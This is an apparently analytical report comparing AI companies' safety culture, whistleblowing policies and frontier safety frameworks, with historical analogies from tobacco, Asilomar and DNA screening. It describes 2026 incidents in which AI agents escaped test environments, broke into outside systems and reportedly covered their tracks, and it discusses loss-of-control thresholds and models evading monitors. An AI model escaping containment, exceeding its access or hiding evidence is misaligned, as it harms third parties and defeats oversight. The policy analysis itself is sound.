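### Why the index suits Chinese companies badly

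The Future of Life Institute cautioned in 2025 that it was grading companies on norms of self-governance and information sharing, which are "far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture" and matter less where the state regulates AI directly. For 2026, the institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law in each domain and let them decide how much to take it into account.

The summaries didn't remove the problem. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, but China has no framework for protecting whistleblowers, and Z.ai skipped those questions. In its recommendations for the Chinese companies, the index also describes leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity". That criticism is fair unless officials are dealing with the hazard, in which case it penalises companies for obeying the government that is supposed to restrain them.

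Different norms don't explain all the low grades, however. Mistral, a French company, scored lower than every Chinese company. The reviewers also praised some Chinese companies' practices, including Alibaba Cloud's openness about its models' tendency to misbehave. The grades are probably most useful for comparing companies that work under similar laws, such as the five American ones.

### How companies handled the incidents of 2026

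A company's response when its own AI causes trouble is better evidence of its safety culture than what it publishes beforehand. There were enough cases in 2026 to attempt a comparison. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies whose AI escaped test environments and targeted real systems that year.

The table shows what is known about the timing. The dates for Hugging Face come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, and those for Anthropic from Anadolu Agency and Reuters. A blank cell means the answer is unknown.

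| Company and incident | Happened | Company knew | Told those affected | Told the public | Did the press or others go first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | | About 21 July | Yes, Hugging Face on 16 July |
| OpenAI: German-language wiki | | | | | Yes, Reuters on 4 September |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare site | | | | | |
| OpenAI: US government sites | Summer | | | By 25 September | |
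| OpenAI: agent reached an outside chatbot | 20 September | | | By 25 September | No |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | | | 30 July | No |
| Anthropic: a fourth incident | | | | By 9 September | |
| Google | | | | | |
| Meta: company attacked during a test | Early August | | | | |

OpenAI's record is the best documented and the most criticised. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) says that OpenAI admitted its part in the July attack only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. That is true, but the dates suggest that OpenAI took a week to notice and then decided to disclose its part within about a day. The German wiki case looks worse. According to Koch, who works with AI whistleblowers, OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it, and refused to tell members of Congress about others.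 Altman said of the delays that "we have not been as fast as we would have liked".

Anthropic disclosed its own incidents before the press reported them. But its models broke into the three organisations during tests that dated back to April, so more than three months may have passed before the public heard. If Anthropic knew in the spring, it took much longer to disclose the incidents than OpenAI took with Hugging Face. If it found out in late July, it disclosed them promptly but had been slow to detect them. Its announcement came about nine days after OpenAI's, so the OpenAI incident may have prompted Anthropic to check for its own.

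Without knowing when each company found out, nobody can tell whether a delay came from slow detection, which suggests weak monitoring, or slow disclosure, which suggests a culture that hides bad news. In Meta's case, the outside firm running the test may have discovered the attack before Meta did. The empty row for Google is not evidence of good or bad conduct.

Incident counts are no better for comparing companies. Suppose agents from each of two companies break into 20 outside systems. If one company checks all its records and reports 20 incidents, while the other checks a twentieth of its records and reports one, the less careful company will look 20 times safer. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised access connected to its systems, according to Geo.tv's *OpenAI firings* (2026), and no comparable figure exists for its rivals. OpenAI's figure could mean that its agents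 behaved worst, that it ran more of them, or that it searched hardest. Agents can also hide the evidence. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* mentions a report by Asymmetric Security that OpenAI's agents covered their tracks after getting into government websites.

### The three researchers OpenAI fired

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research access to its offices for six days, which few companies would do after an embarrassing accident. It then confirmed on 1 October that it had fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information.

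Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that he said managers told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said managers told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident, through a fault in OpenAI's systems, and reported it within minutes.

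OpenAI replied that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns, and that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI did not say what the breach was. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thinks the original reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed for each person even though all three meetings took place at the same time. He adds that the Wall Street Journal later traced the firings to a leak investigation. If someone did leak secrets, a company with an excellent safety culture might also have dismissed them.

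Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI punished dissent. Colleagues have little more information, but they decide whether to speak up based on what they think happened. Three weeks before he lost his job, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. Wang warned afterwards that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next". Staff surveys in September and November would have shown how many people agreed with her.

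### Whistleblowing policies and what the law adds

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was the only one of seven companies in the index to have published its full whistleblowing policy, which it did after the press revealed its restrictive non-disparagement terms. By 2026 Anthropic had published one too. Google and Meta described theirs in the questionnaire. The Future of Life Institute scored all the policies out of 10, using 29 criteria taken partly from international standards. Anthropic got 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0, and none of the others scored above 0.5.

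The best whistleblowing policies are good at receiving complaints but poor at following up on them. Only Anthropic and Mistral got any credit for letting anonymous employees and investigators write to each other, and Mistral got only 2 points. OpenAI got full marks for acknowledging a report within seven days and giving feedback within three months. No company got any points for checking for retaliation in the year after an investigation, or for measuring whether its system worked.

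The detailed scores also included an early sign of what happened in October. Anthropic and Google scored 10 for protecting people who report AI risks to outside safety bodies and regulators, while OpenAI scored 0. A 0 can simply mean that the institute found no information, but OpenAI's staff had no clear written protection for reports to an organisation like METR. Some of them later said that they had lost their jobs because of their contacts with such organisations.

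A good whistleblowing policy doesn't guarantee that a company will treat its critics well. Meta got full marks for listing the kinds of retaliation it forbids, but it also obtained an emergency ruling that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir about the company, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to promise never to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

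Sayidali and colleagues note that ordinary American whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers aren't illegal. California's AI safety law, SB 53, goes further by protecting certain employees who report a substantial danger of catastrophe. It also requires developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed whom the law covers. A federal bill would protect current and former employees and contractors nationwide, but it was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

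The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI law, includes a measure on promoting a "healthy risk culture". In its examples of good practice, leaders explain the safety framework to staff, staff can challenge decisions, and anonymous surveys show that staff feel comfortable raising concerns. The company also tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year, makes the policy easy to find, and doesn't retaliate against workers who take concerns to the authorities. Because these are examples, a company can sign the Code without running a survey or publishing the results.

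### What a fair comparison would look like

A fair comparison would use one anonymous survey, given at every company in the same fortnight. An outside body would write the questions, take the staff list from payroll records, and keep the answers where no employer could see them. It would publish results for safety researchers, other engineers and executives separately, but not for any group small enough to identify people. Staff would rate statements such as these:

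- I could report a safety problem with a model without harming my career.
- I would know whom to tell if a model seemed to be hiding its reasoning.
- When I last reported a problem, someone told me what they had done about it.
- In the past year I have seen my company shorten or skip a safety test to meet a launch date.

The survey would also include a separate question about how likely staff think AI is to cause a catastrophe. If staff at two companies gave very different answers to that question but similar answers to the others, that would suggest companies can have the same safety culture without agreeing about the risk. This would weaken the argument that self-regulation needs shared beliefs.

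Response rates would have to be public because the people who don't answer may be the most frightened. If a fraction r of staff reply, and a fraction p of those feel safe speaking up, the true share for the whole company lies between:

r × p and r × p + (1 − r)

Suppose half of one company's staff reply to a survey and 90 per cent of them feel safe. The true share could be anywhere from 45 to 95 per cent, depending on how the other half feel. At a second company, 90 per cent reply and 75 per cent of them feel safe, so the true share is between 67.5 and 77.5 per cent. The second company's result is lower but is much better evidence of how its staff feel. If 80 per cent of replies are positive, at least seven-eighths of a company's staff must reply for it to be sure of meeting the institute's 70 per cent standard.

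Adapting the survey for Chinese companies would require a less ambiguous word for "safety" than *anquan*. Employees might also doubt that any outsider could keep their answers from the state. It might be wiser to follow each Chinese company's results over time than to rank the companies against American ones.

Companies have understandable reasons to refuse. Lawyers suing over a chatbot's role in a suicide could demand the results, as could the Federal Trade Commission, which was already investigating safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI. Recruiters at rival firms would quote them, and a listed company might have to explain a bad score to its shareholders. AI developers could share the detailed results only among chief executives, as the nuclear operators' institute, INPO, does. They could then publish just the response rates and a few totals. The company that expected to do best might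 also agree first, and its rivals would then have to explain why they hadn't. But that pressure has limits, since four of the nine companies in the index ignored its questionnaire and went on selling their models.

The results would also be easy to distort. Managers could tell staff that a poor score would hurt the share price, and many employees of AI companies own shares, unlike most nurses who fill in hospital surveys. A company could leave out contractors, or hold the survey just after paying bonuses. Employees who want a slowdown might exaggerate their fears to embarrass their employer. The outside body could reduce these problems by choosing the date itself, including people who had left in the past year, and asking more about events than about feelings. It could then compare the answers with the company's records. If a third of engineers said they had seen a safety test cut short and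 the company had recorded no such case, the assessors could begin their interviews by asking about those tests.

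## Where companies that disagree about misalignment adopt the same misuse safeguards

In their published safety frameworks, companies whose leaders disagree about losing control of AI have promised much the same precautions against biological weapons. No outside body has yet asked staff at rival developers the same questions, so this comparison rests on the published documents.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish thresholds beyond which it would consider a model's risks intolerable, to explain how it would keep the risks below them, and not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards couldn't do that. Four more companies signed later, and by December 2025 twelve had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The commitments let each company choose its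 own thresholds, so a company could sign without deciding which catastrophe was likely.

### What each framework covers

The table below compares seven developers. The row for Anthropic is based on the 8 July version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The row for OpenAI is based on the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new laws. The other five rows give the position that METR found in December 2025.

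| Company | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | AI that does AI research | Misalignment or loss of control | Would it stop development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No threshold | Yes | Yes | It would delay in some cases, depending on its rivals |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly "exploratory" | Yes, at a "Critical" threshold, until it has specified safeguards |
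| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under some conditions |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, if it can't reduce a critical risk |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No such condition |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, under "advanced autonomy" | Yes, under some conditions |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No such condition |

METR also found that all seven companies promised to protect their models' weights, to add safeguards before releasing a dangerous model, and to hold back a release if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and dropped its general pledge to pause.

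Leaders' statements about the danger predict these entries only roughly. Meta, whose chief executive opposes a common slowdown, had no threshold for loss of control, while xAI, whose founder has often warned of catastrophe, had one. But Meta promised to stop developing a model if it couldn't reduce a critical risk, and METR found no such promise from xAI. xAI also describes its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize".

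Anthropic's July 2026 policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, which is another reason not to infer a company's beliefs from the table. Amodei put cyberattacks first among the dangers of AI in June 2026, and METR had listed them among the threats in Anthropic's policy six months earlier.

### Nearly the same biological safeguards

A model meets Anthropic's lower threshold for biology if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It meets OpenAI's if it gives a novice, defined as anyone with basic relevant training, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Microsoft describes the person being helped as moderately skilled, with a scientific education. Google DeepMind describes people with low to medium resources, and Meta describes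 small groups with low or moderate skill.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft also plan for a model that helps experts create a new weapon. Anthropic describes this case in the most detail. It asks whether a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred specialists in the world it would otherwise need. The weapon would have to be able to do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

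Anthropic and OpenAI respond to the lower threshold in similar ways:

| Purpose | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent a dangerous answer | Filters at least as robust as its first ones | A model that refuses and resists attempts to get round its refusals |
| Catch people who keep trying | Threat intelligence, and rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses | Automated and human monitoring of use |
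| Let legitimate scientists work | Exemptions for trusted users | Access for people whom OpenAI has reason to trust |
| Prevent theft of the model | Security controls on the weights | Security controls that meet its "High" standard |

OpenAI presents its measures against misuse as examples rather than a fixed checklist, so the match could be looser in practice than it looks.

Anthropic (2026) reproduces an October 2024 plan for how the layers were meant to work together. A filter would score an answer while the model was still writing it, so the system could intervene before the user had read it all. A cheaper model would later scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model for closer analysis. If somebody got around the filters, staff would quickly retrain them. None of this depends on whether the model has aims of its own, so a company could run the same system because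 it fears terrorists, lawsuits or a regulator.

OpenAI has also borrowed from Meta and Anthropic, though the three companies disagree about open release and about how much authority to give AI. In its footnotes, OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its criteria for which hazards to track, and notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's.

The law also explains some of the similarity. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define thresholds for catastrophic risk, and signatories to the EU's Code of Practice commit to defining measurable tiers of risk. Companies that follow the same rules will tend to produce similar documents.

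The companies judge their models against different baselines, which would matter in a shared standard. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its own with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the best models of 2023 as an example of its baseline. These three baselines are fixed, but Meta asks whether frontier AI would "uniquely enable" an attack. Depending on how Meta reads that phrase, a model might seem less unique once other companies have released similar ones.

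The safeguards also suit only some releases, since a filter does nothing once people can download the weights. To address this, OpenAI's framework counts publishing the weights as a change that may require a new assessment. If OpenAI plans to publish them, the framework also calls for testers to retrain the model as an attacker would.

### Where the loss-of-control provisions differ

Anthropic and OpenAI describe loss of control less similarly than they describe biological weapons, although leaders at both companies take it seriously.

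| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | AI with enough access and capacity for subterfuge that its sabotage could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much likelier | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Test | What the model can do, whether it tends to deceive, and how well staff monitor it | How autonomous the model is and how well it can evade monitoring, in three tiers |
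| Consequence | A public account of the risk, and an expectation that Anthropic can argue sabotage is unlikely | No release if the remaining risk is too high |

The two definitions could classify the same model differently. Anthropic's threshold depends partly on how much people rely on a system and what it has access to. A moderately capable model might cross that threshold if the company used it to write the code that monitors other models, but not if it only answered customers' questions. OpenAI's tiers mostly describe what a model can do, so the model would probably be in the same tier in both jobs.

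OpenAI calls its tiers outside AI self-improvement "exploratory" and warns that they may change substantially. It published the tiers in May 2026 in the document on legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) says the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. That framework treats a model's ability to resist shutdown or undermine safeguards as a subject for research and sets no High or Critical threshold for it. Legal duties may therefore have led OpenAI to write thresholds for loss of control before its researchers thought they had good ones.

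Both companies define their thresholds more precisely for AI that does AI research, but they use different numbers. Anthropic would count its threshold as crossed if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also do so if AI progress became twice as fast as it had been without much help from AI, and automation was a plausible cause. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires either a superhuman research agent or progress, sustained for several months, that produces a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

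If automation made progress three times as fast as both companies' baselines, Anthropic would consider its threshold crossed, but OpenAI would not unless it also had a superhuman research agent. Without one, the model would reach at most OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, which requires stronger security but not a halt.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had doubled in speed within a year may not mean that Anthropic is close to its threshold, because such tasks are only part of overall capability and progress a year earlier may already have included some help from AI. In July Anthropic also said it will not count the threshold as crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other sources of progress run out, so that overall progress stays level. It argued that this trend might continue rather than accelerate, and admitted that the threshold had been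 hard to define.

The two companies would also respond differently. OpenAI would halt development until it had specified safeguards good enough for the Critical level. Anthropic would keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' alignment and submit its risk report to an outside reviewer. Anthropic expects to lead the industry in reducing these risks but says it can't, on its own, guarantee the safety of such advanced AI.

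### Agreement on rules without agreement on reasons

In 1995, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a similar pattern, which he called an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a rule or decision but disagree about the reasons for it. For example, people might all want to protect an endangered species, some because they value it for its own sake and others because it could contribute to medicine. Sunstein thought judges often work this way. A panel can decide a case without settling which theory of justice is right, so it doesn't have to tell the losing side that its deepest beliefs are wrong.

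Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in 2021, when researchers worried about AI's present harms were quarrelling with researchers worried about its long-term dangers. Stix and Maas proposed that the two groups set the quarrel aside and work together on policies both had reason to support.

Meta and Anthropic can each require biological safeguards without agreeing about loss of control. Protecting a model's weights is an even better example of a safeguard that such companies can share. METR found that 11 of the 12 published frameworks included weight protection.

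Companies that adopt the same safeguard for different reasons may disagree about when to make exceptions. Suppose a vaccine researcher asks two companies to switch off their biology filters for her. A company that installed the filter to stop terrorists could check who she is and agree, but one that installed it to avoid bad headlines might refuse, since helping her would bring it little benefit and might embarrass it.

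### When a safeguard is worth its cost

A simple model shows why companies with very different beliefs can adopt one safeguard and divide over another. Suppose a company adopts a safeguard whenever the loss it expects to prevent is greater than the cost:

p × r × L > c

Here p is the probability of a catastrophe, r is the share of that probability the safeguard removes, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and c is the cost of the safeguard. The safeguard breaks even when p equals c ÷ (r × L). With invented figures and a loss of $1,000 billion, the results are:

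| Safeguard | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on biology questions | $0.05 billion | One half | 0.01% |
| Delay to a training run | $2 billion | One tenth | 2% |

One hypothetical company puts the chance of a misuse catastrophe at 1 per cent and of a misalignment catastrophe at 10 per cent. Its rival puts them at 0.1 and 0.5 per cent. Both install the filter, because even the rival's estimate for misuse is ten times the break-even point, but only the first company delays its training run.

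Whether the two companies make the same choice depends less on how far apart their estimates are than on whether the break-even point lies between them. If they put the chance of a misalignment catastrophe at 3 and 60 per cent, they would still disagree by a factor of 20, but both would delay because both estimates would be above the break-even point.

This calculation assumes that each company cares about the whole loss. A company worth $50 billion can lose only $50 billion, or 5 per cent of the total. If it counts only its own loss, the break-even probability rises to 0.2 per cent for the filter and 40 per cent for the delay. The rival would then skip the filter, and the first company would go ahead with training despite believing there was a one in ten chance of disaster. An outsider might wrongly conclude that the first company didn't take misalignment seriously.

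The model leaves out how other companies behave. If attackers can switch to another company's model, the filter might remove only a tenth of the risk, but it would still be worth installing at any probability above 0.05 per cent. Competition matters more for a delay. If a less careful rival takes the lead, the delay might not reduce the risk and could even increase it. Anthropic gives this as its reason for no longer promising safeguards regardless of what rivals do. But companies that delayed together would lose fewer customers to one another. If that cut the cost of the delay to $0.4 billion for each, the break-even probability would fall to 0.4 per cent, and both companies in the example would accept the delay.

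Companies may also disagree about the other quantities. Nobody has measured how much of the misalignment risk a delay removes, so one company might say a tenth and another a hundredth. Someone who thinks AI could end humanity may think $1,000 billion is too low a value for the loss. The cost should include more than lost profit, since a filter will sometimes block an honest scientist's request and a delay postpones whatever good the model would have done.

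### Misalignment safeguards adopted as cybersecurity

Companies that doubt the risk of misalignment may still have reason to adopt a safeguard against it. In August 2026 OpenAI made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. It works token by token and adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing required, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If a training run cost $5 billion, another invented figure, the monitoring would cost $1 billion. If the monitoring removed a tenth of the misalignment risk, a company that considered only misalignment would want it if it put that risk above 1 per cent.

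OpenAI had more immediate reasons. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, its upcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. The Next Web reports that OpenAI admitted it had not been monitoring the model that escaped.

OpenAI's framework had already linked misuse and misalignment. A model at its High threshold for hacking must have safeguards against misalignment before the company uses it internally on a large scale. Such a model might be able to escape its isolated test environment or disable the software that monitors it. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described containing models during research, then testing their alignment and watching them closely once staff used them.

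A company that thinks misalignment is a fantasy could accept all of this to avoid paying for the damage when its agents break into someone else's network. But a company that monitored its models only for hacking would have little reason to check whether one was quietly steering its alignment research towards methods that don't work, because that would harm no customer and might break no law.

### How firm the agreement is

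Companies can agree on a threshold because its wording is loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review of the 2025 version, called the High threshold for hacking "pretty vague" and found it unclear how much assurance the misuse safeguards would need to provide.

A lawyer at Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought the model that attacked Hugging Face seemed to have met the Critical threshold, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). Tyler Johnson, who founded a watchdog called the Midas Project, agreed, because the model had worked on its own for a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described Astra as the first model the company had placed at the Critical level, so OpenAI evidently had not placed the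 attacking model there.

The text allows either conclusion. A model can meet the threshold by finding unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", but Hugging Face is a single company. A model can also meet it by carrying out a novel attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. Johnson's description of the attack comes close to that, depending on what counts as novel. If OpenAI and its critics can't agree on how to apply OpenAI's own threshold to a known attack, rival companies would probably also disagree about how to apply a shared one.

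Companies also handle doubt differently. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, though it admitted the judgement was "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it couldn't rule it out.

The Astra case also showed that OpenAI enforces its own rule on halting. In August OpenAI paused some training and put its largest run on hold. On 1 September it announced that Astra was Critical and described stronger safeguards for releasing it. This may well have satisfied the rule, but OpenAI wrote the rule, judged the model and decided which safeguards were adequate. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Two weeks before the announcement, OpenAI was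 still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Each company can change its rules alone. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and three of them revised a threshold. Its board approves changes after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and no competitor or regulator has to agree. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in 2025 and moved nuclear weapons to its list of research subjects. Revisions can improve rules, and OpenAI gave reasons for both changes. But the companies' rules on biology match only because each company has separately chosen to keep them.

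One company's revision can also influence the others. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* raises the concern that other developers will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but argues that it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, notes that the old policy had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones.

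Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group includes its biological filters. Anthropic promises to delay development to make a stronger safety case only if it has a significant lead, or if every rival with a comparably advanced model can make a strong safety case for that model. This is roughly what the break-even model would predict, since only the more burdensome safeguard depends on competitors.

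OpenAI's exception is broader and could affect the biological safeguards too. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, someone may soon publish a model that can help a novice make a weapon and that anyone can run without filters. OpenAI could then remain more protective than that developer with minimal safeguards.

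A careless developer could also release Anthropic from its commitment to delay until it matched its rivals' safety. The commitment would not apply if four of Anthropic's five most advanced rivals had strong safeguards and the fifth had none.

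## Industries whose firms disputed the hazard

The AI developers' shared safeguards against biological weapons are only a few years old, too new to show whether a common rule lasts when companies disagree about the danger it addresses. Other industries have longer records. Biologists, DNA suppliers and oil companies have all disagreed among themselves about a hazard or about what to do about it. Tobacco companies, by contrast, jointly denied the hazard.

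### When an industry agrees on a false belief

In December 1953, after researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the leading American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. The next month they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They claimed that nobody had proved cigarettes caused lung cancer, and promised to pay for research. In 1994 the chief executives of seven tobacco companies told Congress that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive, although internal documents later showed that some of their scientists had known for decades that it was.

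A company that admitted the danger would have invited lawsuits, so no formal body had to enforce this common position. It held until 1997, when Liggett, one of the smaller companies, admitted as part of a legal settlement that smoking was addictive and caused cancer. In 2006 a federal judge found that the major companies had conspired to deceive the public.

The tobacco companies met many of the conditions thought necessary for self-regulation. They were few, they shared a public view of the hazard, and each would suffer if another publicly departed from that view. They used these advantages to protect a false claim. Even if every AI developer agreed about loss of control, outsiders would still have to find out whether the developers were right. As long as Amodei and Zuckerberg disagree in public, a regulator can at least hear both cases from people who know the technology.

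### How biologists agreed on rules without agreeing on the risk

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to do this with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Other scientists feared that the bacteria might escape, infect people and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off some experiments with this "recombinant" DNA. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the pause.

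Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference disagreed about how dangerous recombinant DNA research was. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter calling for a pause, now wanted the pause to end, and Joshua Lederberg worried that provisional rules would become law. Others thought some experiments were too dangerous to attempt. Nobody had much evidence. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) admitted that their assessments of the risks "may differ" and that estimates would be intuitive at first. They wrote that few if any participants thought the work entirely free of risk.

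The participants agreed that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk of each experiment. They set out four levels and a list of experiments that nobody should do yet:

| Level | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats; no eating or smoking |
| Low | Copying DNA from most cold-blooded animals | Restricted access; no sucking liquids up a pipette by mouth |
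| Moderate | Copying DNA from mammals or birds, which might contain hidden viruses | Gloves, low air pressure to keep germs in, weakened bacteria |
| High | Making an organism that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste |
| Deferred | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs | None thought good enough yet |

People who disagreed about the risk could accept this scheme because it started strict and could loosen later. Those who thought the danger was imaginary could expect the precautions to last only a few years, while those who were frightened got protection until the risk was better understood. Both groups had to believe that evidence would arrive and that the others would follow it.

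The scheme also relied on a safeguard that reduced the risk whatever its size. Scientists could breed bacteria unable to survive outside a laboratory, and Berg and colleagues expected these to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". Suppose one biologist thought an experiment had a one in a thousand chance of starting an epidemic and another thought it was one in a million. If the weakened bacteria were a thousand times less likely to survive an escape, both estimates would fall by a factor of a thousand. The estimates would still differ by the same factor, but the more worried biologist might now be willing to go ahead.

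The Asilomar rules asked individual scientists to comply until their governments wrote their own codes. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Asilomar Conference*, the rules became the model for the guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. NIH issued the first version in June 1976, and a laboratory that broke the guidelines could lose its grants. Companies that took no federal money didn't have to follow them, though many said they would.

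NIH began to relax the guidelines substantially in 1978. By then infectious disease specialists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of bacteria was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. When researchers later gave mice bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse tumour virus, the mice didn't become infected in the way people had feared. By the early 1980s scientists could do most recombinant DNA experiments with ordinary precautions.

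The rules held, and were loosened roughly as planned. But many of the people who judged the evidence also wanted to do the experiments, and they reached the conclusion that suited them. They seem to have been right, since no epidemic followed. An AI developer that relaxed its own threshold would have a similar conflict of interest, but no funder like NIH would have to approve the change.

### Two codes for screening DNA orders

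By the mid-2000s scientists could order genes over the internet, and many suppliers screened orders for parts of dangerous viruses. In the process that *Double-Edged DNA* (Tucker 2010, *Issues in Science and Technology*) describes, software compared each order with the genes of known pathogens. If the software found a close match, a human expert judged whether the sequence was dangerous and whether the customer had a legitimate use for it.

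In 2009, gene suppliers argued over whether they needed experts to review orders. The two largest, DNA2.0 in California and Geneart in Germany, proposed to rely on software and a frequently updated list of harmful sequences, which would be faster and save them from paying specialists. Neither denied that a terrorist might order a gene, but they disagreed with other suppliers about how much protection was enough. Blue Heron Biotechnology, which had screened orders since the early 2000s, had found many pathogen sequences but no malicious customer. A supplier could conclude from this either that reviewers were a waste of money or that screening had scared criminals away.

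Other companies objected that the proposal was weaker than what they already did, and by September DNA2.0 and Geneart had backed down. Two industry groups published codes that November: the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), made up of five German companies, and the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), made up of five larger suppliers, including DNA2.0 and Geneart.

| | Software-only proposal | IASB code | IGSC protocol |
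|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | The two largest suppliers | Any company that wanted to take part | Five companies with over 80 per cent of the market, in secret |
| What the supplier compares | The order and a fixed list of harmful sequences | The order and the genes of listed pathogens | The full order and international gene databases |
| Human review | None | An expert assesses each match | An expert reviews each worrying match |
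| When to refuse | | If the supplier can't confirm that the customer is legitimate | If the order encodes a whole listed virus or working toxin, or the customer seems suspicious |

Tucker found the two codes "remarkably similar". The companies couldn't agree on one text mainly because they disagreed about who would control it. The IASB wanted a technical expert group to settle the details, but Blue Heron and Geneart refused to hand important decisions to people who didn't answer to the participating companies. Smaller suppliers objected to the IGSC because only its members could change the protocol.

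The firms' practices were already close. Lok reports in *Gene-makers put forward security standards* that Geneart and Blue Heron both said their existing screening differed little from the IASB's code. Blue Heron's chief scientist, John Mulligan, predicted that companies might sign different documents but "it's going to come to the same thing". He was largely right, since the IGSC's updated protocol still sent flagged orders to a human expert, according to SynBioBeta.

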